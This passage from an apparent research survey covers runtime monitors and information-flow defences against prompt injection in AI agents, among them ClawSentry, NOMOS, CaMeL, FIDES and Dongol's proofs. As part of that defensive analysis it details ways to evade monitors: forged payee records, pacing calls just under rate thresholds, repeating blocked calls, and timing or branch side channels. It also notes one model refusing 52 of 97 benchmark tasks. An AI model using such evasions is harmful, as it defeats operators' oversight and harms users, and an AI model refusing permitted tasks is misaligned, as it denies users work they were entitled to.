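Most of the STAC attacks that the rules missed ended in an action outside the five groups, such as editing a spam filter or a calendar entry. On AgentDojo the results varied widely with the kind of work. In banking the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, while in travel they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of ordinary runs. The AgentDojo detection rates are probably a little too high, because a run counts as caught if any call in it breaks a rule, even if that call is a payment the user asked for.

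### How many of the rules needed history

All five rules check for an earlier approval, but no AgentDojo run contains one, so the verdict there depended only on the type of the current call. A list of risky words would have given the same results. Only six of the 483 STAC chains include a call that the monitor could take for an approval.

In one of those six, looking at history made the result worse. The agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted the record. The monitor mistook the agent's own call to that tool for an approval and allowed the deletion. An approval has to come from someone other than the agent, or an attacker can make the agent supply it.

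These results are good evidence for per-action checks. The STAC attacks are designed so that no single step looks wrong, but a crude check on the type of call flags seven in ten of them, because most end in a deletion, a payment or a message. An operator whose agent rarely needs to take these actions can stop many attacks by requiring approval for each one. For a banking assistant, though, the same check would interrupt about four in five ordinary tasks.

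The study can't show that history is useless, because in AgentDojo the user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later. Kekatos and colleagues also looked at 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that are instructed to ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of the conversations, the user gave permission before the agent made a change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks a history rule would catch.

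### A rule about known payees

The rule about known payees did need history, and it reduced false alarms. In the banking runs, a rule against every unapproved transfer flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 11 of 25 ordinary runs. Allowing transfers to payees already in the account records lowered these figures to 70.0% and 6 of 25. A similar rule for email, which allowed messages to people in the user's directory, cut false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 ordinary banking runs across all the models in AgentDojo's recordings.

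An attacker can write to the history that such a rule reads. When the researchers planted a single line naming the attacker as a recipient, formatted like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. The email rule failed in 99% of cases. The researchers then changed the rules to accept a name only if a lookup by the agent had returned it. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and the rules caught as many attacks as before.

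An attacker may be able to get around that remedy by sending the user a cent. The payee rule counts past senders as known, and the attacker would then appear in the genuine records as one. Counting only people whom the user has paid would close this gap.

Rules about timing have not been tested against attacks. None of the attack collections records when calls took place, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs. In one, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours, because the rule required consent less than 24 hours old. This shows that the logic can express such rules, but not that they catch anything in practice.

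### Alarms for fast calls

ClawSentry, a monitor that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *ClawSentry*, uses short time windows to notice an agent that suddenly speeds up. It checks each call before it runs and raises a risk score when a session reaches any of these thresholds:

- 10 calls to one tool within 5 seconds
- 20 calls to one tool within 60 seconds
- 60 calls in total within 60 seconds

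The operator can change all of these numbers. These thresholds are weaker than strict rate limits because reaching one doesn't block the call. The burst of 10 calls sets a speed signal to 2, and the slower bursts set it to at least 1. In the settings Wang and colleagues used for their tests, ClawSentry multiplies this signal by 0.25 and adds the result to the score. Ten quick calls therefore add 0.5, just enough for a "medium" rating if nothing else looks suspicious. A "high" rating starts at 1.2. The score mostly determines how closely ClawSentry examines a call, and fixed rules or a reviewing model then decide whether to block it.

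Speed is a useful warning sign because few users need ten emails sent in five seconds. But many agents are too slow to trigger an alarm set at that rate. An agent that takes four seconds over each step and makes one call at a time makes 15 calls a minute, so injected text could keep it working continuously without triggering the alarm. The alarm is more likely to catch a script or an agent that makes several calls at once.

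### A day just below the threshold

A patient attacker can stay under the thresholds and still do a great deal. The table gives the fastest pace that avoids each one, taken separately:

| Threshold | Fastest pace below it | Calls in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 calls to one tool in 5 seconds | 9 every 5 seconds | 155,520 |
| 60 calls in total in 60 seconds | 59 a minute | 84,960 |
| 20 calls to one tool in 60 seconds | 19 a minute | 27,360 |

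An attacker who needs only one tool can make 27,360 calls a day and stay below the lowest threshold. If each call were a payment of 50 dollars, the total would be 1,368,000 dollars. At that rate, the forty payments in the invoice example would take just over two minutes. A leak can take even fewer calls. The nine visits that spelled out a name in the ZombieAgent attack would stay below every threshold even if they all came at once. ClawSentry also starts a new count for each session.

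A limit of *k* calls in each window of length *w* allows about *kt*/*w* calls in time *t*. Tightening the limit doesn't help much, because ordinary work comes in bursts. To hold an agent to 100 calls a day through spacing alone, the operator would have to allow only one call every 14.4 minutes, and a task of 15 calls would take more than three hours.

A rate limit alone doesn't cap the total number of calls, so an operator can set a total as well. Suppose the operator allows 19 calls a minute and 200 a day. The agent can still work quickly, but an attacker going at full speed reaches the total after about ten and a half minutes. The rate limit gives an alert user those ten minutes to notice something wrong. For payments, the total should be in dollars, since 200 payments of $50 would still add up to $10,000.

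### Remembering what the monitor refused

ClawSentry also keeps a record of the calls it has refused during a session. If it stops an agent from deleting a file of passwords, the agent may try again with a different command or a small script. ClawSentry compares the effect and target of each new call with those of the refused calls. It handles clear repeats by fixed rules and sends doubtful cases to a reviewing model.

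Wang and colleagues tested the whole system against malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. Across five agents, attacks succeeded 33.5% to 49.7% of the time without ClawSentry and 9.1% to 15.0% with it. When they switched off the memory of refusals in a smaller test, the success rate rose from 12.7% to 19.3%. The difference was about four attacks, so it could be chance. They did not test the speed thresholds separately.

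### How models respond to a blocked call

Replaying old recordings can't show how a refusal changes what the agent does next. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) ran seven models on procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls, with rules about which tools to use, in what order and how often. The tools did simple arithmetic and there was no attacker, so the violations were the models' own mistakes.

A monitor can block a call only if the calls so far, including that one, break a rule. For example, it can stop a payment that comes before its approval, but it can't enforce a rule that the agent must eventually close every file it opens, because the agent could still close them at any time before the run ends.

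The researchers compared two ways of blocking. With "block-and-warn", the model received a warning and could continue. With "soft-block", the run ended after three violations of the same rule. The table shows how often each model reached the correct answer:

| Model | No blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
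| Gemma 4 26B | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |

Elkoussy and Perez report that block-and-warn raised accuracy by 1.9 points on average, with large gains for two models and losses for the other five. Soft-block lowered accuracy for all seven. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage, for example if it has cancelled one booking and not yet made the replacement.

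Models repeated a blocked call straight away in only 2.4% of the 135,223 recorded violations. They usually tried something different, which added about 6 calls per run for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 10 for Gemma 4 26B. Each attempt uses tokens even if the monitor refuses it, so a cost cut-off has to count refused attempts too.

Block-and-warn is unsuitable as a defence because the monitor lets a blocked call through if the model's next call is identical. Treating the repeat as a deliberate override may be sensible when the rule itself could be wrong, but an attacker would only have to tell the agent to repeat any call that fails.

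### Rules compiled from a written policy

Someone has to write these rules, and most companies have their policies in ordinary prose. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a program that turns such a document into rules for a monitor:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times.
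3. Ordinary code repairs or rejects rules that can't work, and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. The monitor applies the finished rules to each call, without using a model.

In the third step, the code found faults in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. The shop's policy required identifying the customer before doing anything else, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the ones that identify customers. Another proposed rule would have required the customer's permission to look up a flight. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, ten airline rules and five shop rules remained.

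Some mistakes in a rule appear only when it is applied. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to old conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successfully completed tasks.

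The monitor relies only on facts recorded from tool results and the user's own messages. It ignores anything the agent says, so an injected instruction can't get a payment through by convincing the agent that the user has agreed. Each confirmation covers one change. If the change fails, the agent has to ask again, whereas CapLease would resend the original call.

With Gemma 4 26B as the agent, the share of changes that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). In the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of handwritten rules, which counts a second change made on a single "yes" as a violation. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the airline's starting share is 36.8%, so the improvement is smaller but still large. The agent completed about as many of the shop's tasks as before and completed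 the airline's tasks more consistently.

The rule requiring confirmation accounted for 61% of the airline monitor's refusals and 84% of the shop monitor's. This rule depends on history, since the monitor must track whether the customer has said yes and whether the agent has already used that yes. In these tests, unlike the AgentDojo tests of approval rules, the agent could ask the customer for confirmation and get a reply.

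Yu and colleagues also tested the monitor on AgentDojo, for which they had to write the policies themselves, knowing what the attacks were. In banking, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the monitor and never in 288 runs with it. When there was no attack, the monitor reduced the share of banking tasks that the agent completed from 79.2% to 70.8%. It reduced completion far more on Slack, where the agent completed only 14.3% of tasks. The Slack rules let the agent act only on people and addresses that the user had named, but Slack tasks often involve ones that the agent finds by reading.

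The attacks in these tests made false claims in text, including claims written to fit the rules. Unlike the planted lines in the study by Kekatos and colleagues, they did not forge the account records that the rules use.

In 8 of the 288 banking runs, the agent also sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The rule allows any number of such payments. As with split transfers, only a cap on the running total would limit the loss.

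## What budgets, revoked tools and approvals can be proved to guarantee

A proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, while tests only show how a monitor handles the attacks that were tried. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves such results for budgets, revoked tools and approvals, and also proves that each of them leaks when a developer sets it up badly.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

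Dongol studies agents in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent sees any untrusted text. A trusted interpreter then runs the steps, using the language model for those that need it, such as summarising an email. A runtime monitor decides on every tool call and every read of untrusted text. An injection succeeds when the model makes a call that isn't in the plan or corrupts a value that the plan uses.

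A leak is hard to define for such an agent. The classical definition of security, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the user's private data. This would rule out a useful assistant. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger who asks will learn when she is free, as she intended. Calling the assistant insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction would also be too strict. If a stranger writes "send your calendar" and the model obeys, the stranger learns only what a meeting request would have revealed.

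Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. Let *O*(*s*, *a*) be what the attacker sees when the private data is *s* and the attacker sends the text *a*, and let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the same for the reference agent. Slightly simplified, the agent is relatively secure if, for all *s*₁, *s*₂ and *a*:

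if *O*(*s*₁, *a*) ≠ *O*(*s*₂, *a*), then there is some text *a*′ for which *V*(*s*₁, *a*′) ≠ *V*(*s*₂, *a*′).

In other words, if an injection lets the attacker distinguish two possible values of the private data, some text sent to the reference agent must also let the attacker distinguish them. Alice's assistant passes when an injection makes it send her calendar. It fails if it also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send that, because the reference agent never sends the code to anyone.

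The definition permits some leaks that Alice would object to. Suppose the plan allows a stranger one guess at her PIN and replies "right" or "wrong". For any two PINs, some guess distinguishes them, so an injection that sends the entire PIN still satisfies the definition. A stricter version, in which *a*′ can't depend on the secret, rules out that injection. Dongol's main results on revoked tools and exact approvals hold for the stricter version too.

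### A budget of one email

In the Budget Race example, the monitor allows one email per run. The plan reads Alice's calendar, a reset code and a stranger's email, and replies with the calendar if the email asks for a meeting. The stranger asks for a meeting but adds an instruction to include the reset code. The model follows this instruction before the plan reaches its own reply.

| Step | Emails left | What the stranger receives |
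|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the calendar and the reset code | 1 | Nothing |
| Agent reads the stranger's email | 1 | Nothing |
| Model obeys and sends the reset code | 0 | The reset code |
| Plan tries to send the calendar, and the monitor refuses | 0 | Nothing more |

Dongol proves that this agent never sends more than one email. The budget limits only the number of emails, so whichever call comes first gets the permission. Here the injected call came first, which gave the stranger the reset code and blocked Alice's reply.

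This is less of a problem for a spending cap because every dollar is worth the same, whereas the harm a message does depends on its contents.

Changing the order fixes the example. In Budget First, the plan sends the calendar before the agent reads the stranger's email. By the time the model reads an injection, the email budget is used up, so the monitor refuses any injected email, whatever it contains. The proof covers every injection that tries to send email, but not injected calls to other tools, which could still leak data if the attacker can see them.

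The order helps only if the planned emails use up the whole budget. If the monitor allowed two emails and the plan sent one, an injection could use the other. The operator must therefore know the exact number in advance, and none of the emails can answer anything the agent reads later. For example, an assistant could send out the week's free times before opening the inbox, or pay the rent before reading any new invoices.

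### The fence theorem

A fence revokes tools when the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol's fence theorem states that every plan is relatively secure under these conditions:

1. At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call.
2. Nothing restores those tools during the run.
3. Each injected instruction produces a single tool call.
4. The model obeys on a schedule that doesn't depend on the private data or on the monitor's answers.
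5. The attacker can see the contents and order of the calls that go out, but not their exact timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the model makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it and the attacker sees nothing, so the reference agent can wait. When the model returns to the plan, both agents make the same calls and get the same answers. The attacker therefore receives the same messages from both. If the run never ends, the theorem also requires that the model doesn't follow injections forever, because a model that did would never return to the plan.

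Revoking a tool prevents a leak only if it happens early enough. In one example, the plan revokes the email tool just after the agent reads a stranger's email and before it reads any new secret. This is too late, because before the tool is revoked, the model can send information left in memory from an earlier session.

The second condition is awkward for an assistant that handles one request after another, because it will need its tools back. If Alice's next request restores the email tool while the hostile email is still in the model's input, the model can obey that email. The operator can safely restore tools only in a fresh session that keeps nothing from untrusted text. Long-term memory can carry such text into a new session. Dongol models a 2024 attack on ChatGPT in which a web page or document planted an instruction in the memory that ChatGPT loads into later conversations. The remedy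 is to treat loading the memory as an untrusted read, which revokes the tools again.

The third condition excludes injections that change data instead of making a call. Suppose the plan reads a secret and a stranger's email, then sends the email back to the stranger. If an injection replaces the stored email with the secret, the plan itself will send the secret. The fence doesn't prevent this if the plan needs the email tool and the monitor has left it available. A model that includes a secret in a summary could cause a similar leak.

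### Tasks that a fence rules out

An agent that loses tools after reading untrusted text can't use those tools to act on what it has read. Asked to "deal with this morning's mail", an email assistant could summarise the messages but couldn't answer a colleague, pay an invoice or open a link.

Dongol also models a reported attack in which an issue posted on a public GitHub repository made a coding agent publish private data in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Revoking the pull request tool stops the attack but also prevents the agent from submitting a fix for the issue, which may be what the user wanted.

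The comparison with the reference agent doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities. Even a monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, so operators have to measure separately how many tasks the agent still completes.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval lets an agent act after it has read untrusted text. Suppose the assistant reads an email, Alice approves a reply and the plan sends it. If her approval permits the next use of the email tool, whatever the message, an injection can use that approval to send out her private data, and her own reply is then blocked. Approving the next use of a tool is the same as granting a budget of one, and it leads to the same race.

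When Alice approves the exact call, the monitor allows a message only if it matches the reply she approved. Dongol proves that the attacker then receives every approved reply once and nothing else. The proof covers every injection that tries to send email, as long as the model doesn't keep following injected instructions forever. CapLease, the ledger that stops one approval from causing several payments, also ties permission to the exact action.

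The timing of a reply can still reveal information about private data. Suppose the injection tells the model to send Alice's private data immediately. If the data differs from the approved reply, the monitor refuses the call and the approved reply goes out when planned. If the two are identical, the monitor allows the call and the reply arrives one step early. An attacker who can measure the timing learns whether the data matches the approved reply.

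Such a coincidence is unlikely, but an attacker could create one. In Dongol's model, the contents of an injected call can depend on anything in the agent's memory, including the approved reply. An injection could therefore send the reply early if the first digit of Alice's PIN is below 5, and otherwise attempt a nonsense message that the monitor refuses. That would leak one bit per reply, as a choice between two links does. Models' response times vary, so the attacker might need many replies to be sure. The operator could also release approved replies only at fixed times.

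The proof also assumes that Alice approves only what she means to send, which the study by Hossain and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

### What the proofs leave out

Dongol gives verdicts on 25 small example agents. The proofs run to about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step. Claude Code helped to write them. Any remaining mistakes are likely to be in how the definitions describe real software. For instance, a real agent might be able to reach a tool without going through the monitor.

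Some of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attacks in the example. One agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter's address, and it is secure against two particular injections. A different injection fetches the newsletter if a secret is 0 and tries a forbidden address otherwise, so the attacker learns the secret from whether the fetch happens. Dongol's main definition of an attacker doesn't count this as a leak because it compares only runs with the same number of calls. A second definition, which includes timing, does. The gap doesn't weaken the fence theorem, since no injected call gets past the fence. But if an operator relies on a budget or a list of permitted addresses, the number of calls can still carry information.

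The proofs cover leaks but not harmful actions that leak nothing. If the forged invoice makes an agent pay the attacker 2,000 dollars, and the payments don't depend on any secret, the agent still counts as relatively secure. A fence around the payment tool would block those payments, but the theorem doesn't cover financial losses.

The proofs also exclude agents whose model chooses every call, because such an agent has no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow. This excludes the email assistant as described at the start and many of the agents in the earlier experiments. The proofs also exclude tools whose replies depend on the request, such as the website that Paul used against Claude, whose server could choose each page after seeing which link Claude had followed.

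### CaMeL writes the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one way to build an agent with a fixed plan. It divides the work between two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the task as a Python program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values for the program to use. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The interpreter checks these tags against a policy before each tool call.

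If the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice, the program might contain a single payment. Hidden text calling for forty payments can't add any more to the program. It could still cause the quarantined model to report the wrong amount, so the operator also needs a policy covering the amount.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent passes work to others, using a version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks per model. Running CaMeL in every agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because one agent had passed untrusted text to another as if it were an instruction. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, which sends such text through a separate channel, stopped every attack.

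The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them. AssetOpsBench consists of industrial maintenance tasks.

| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | AgentDojo version, no CaMeL | AgentDojo version, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
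| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

(Fable 5's figures for the AgentDojo version leave out 52 of the 97 tasks, which it refused to do.)

Most of the losses arose because the privileged model had to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when an email shows that the task needs one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses in stronger models, though Fable 5 lost more on AssetOpsBench than GPT-4.1 did.

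Tags on data also don't cover information revealed by which branch the program takes. In one of Dongol's examples, the program queries the quarantined model and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so the tag check allows them, but an injection can make the answer depend on Alice's private notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent such leaks, but Dongol didn't model it.

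### FIDES labels what the model has read

FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the model keep planning as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything derived from several sources counts as untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. Ordinary code then enforces two rules:

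- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

An operator can apply either rule or both to a tool. FIDES keeps the planning model's input trusted by hiding untrusted text in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading. If the model opens a variable, FIDES treats all of the model's later decisions as untrusted. Dongol's fence applies the same idea to the whole input.

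The model can also ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about a hidden text. An operator may choose to trust the answer, since an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. But ten such answers can steer an agent among 1,024 paths, so the operator might want to limit the number of questions too.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, and none succeeded once Costa and colleagues enforced the rules. The agents also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack:

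| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other failures happened because the model handled variables incorrectly. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, though both models are now old.

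### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for developers and needs no special interpreter or labels. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

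The email assistant has all three. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require the user to check drafts to untrusted recipients before it sends them. An agent may also change its permissions partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then giving up outside communication before it opens internal systems. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent that can both read the inbox and fetch web pages leaks an account number, but it is secure with either tool alone.

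Meta warns that a user may confirm a request without reading it, and that the rule fits poorly with agents that work in the background, where there may be nobody to ask.

### Restricting influence instead of counting

Supporters of these designs mostly compare them with trained models and filters, which make attacks less likely but can't rule them out. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo at comparable task performance. The same argument applies to budgets, which permit anything within the cap, including one email containing a reset code. If a stranger's text can't determine the agent's actions, it can't cause even that one email to be sent, and the operator doesn't have to guess how many emails or page visits are normal.

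These defenses can still let an agent repeat an allowed action too many times. If the user says "pay the invoices in my inbox", a CaMeL program will probably contain a loop, and an attacker can make it run more times by sending more invoices. FIDES always allows actions that its operator considers harmless, so a page that keeps the agent reading could run up the model bill without breaking either rule. The Rule of Two would allow a research assistant with no private data to send any number of web requests.

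The two approaches can share a monitor. Costa and colleagues point out that their monitor could also check the sequence of earlier actions, which would let it keep a running total. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the GAAP system already records what an agent has disclosed across tasks.

The main objection is that the agent becomes less useful. On a version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 completed 13.4 percentage points fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it, even though none of the attacks tested had succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. Those attacks were not tailored to GPT-5.5, and a determined attacker would probably do better. But an operator whose agent does low-risk work may reasonably prefer a robust model and a small budget.

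Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that the usual comparison is unfair. Designs like FIDES and CaMeL complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks, but that figure applies only when nobody is available to approve a blocked action. Many ordinary agents ask a person before every risky step. Basic flow rules cut the approvals needed for completed tasks by up to a third without reducing task completion. Their own design, Prudentia, tells the model the rules so that it can plan around them, and it needed up to 47% fewer approvals than FIDES. *SPIDES* (2026) reports a similar gain for browser agents, with no successful attacks, but it relies on operators to label the elements of each page.

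Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it lets the user endorse a text. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But an endorsement is even broader than approval of a tool, so a user who endorses the forged invoice without seeing the white text has authorised every instruction in it. A budget of ten actions would limit the damage, but an injected action could take one of the ten places, as in Budget Race. It would be safer to show the user the ten exact actions and ask for one approval of the whole list.
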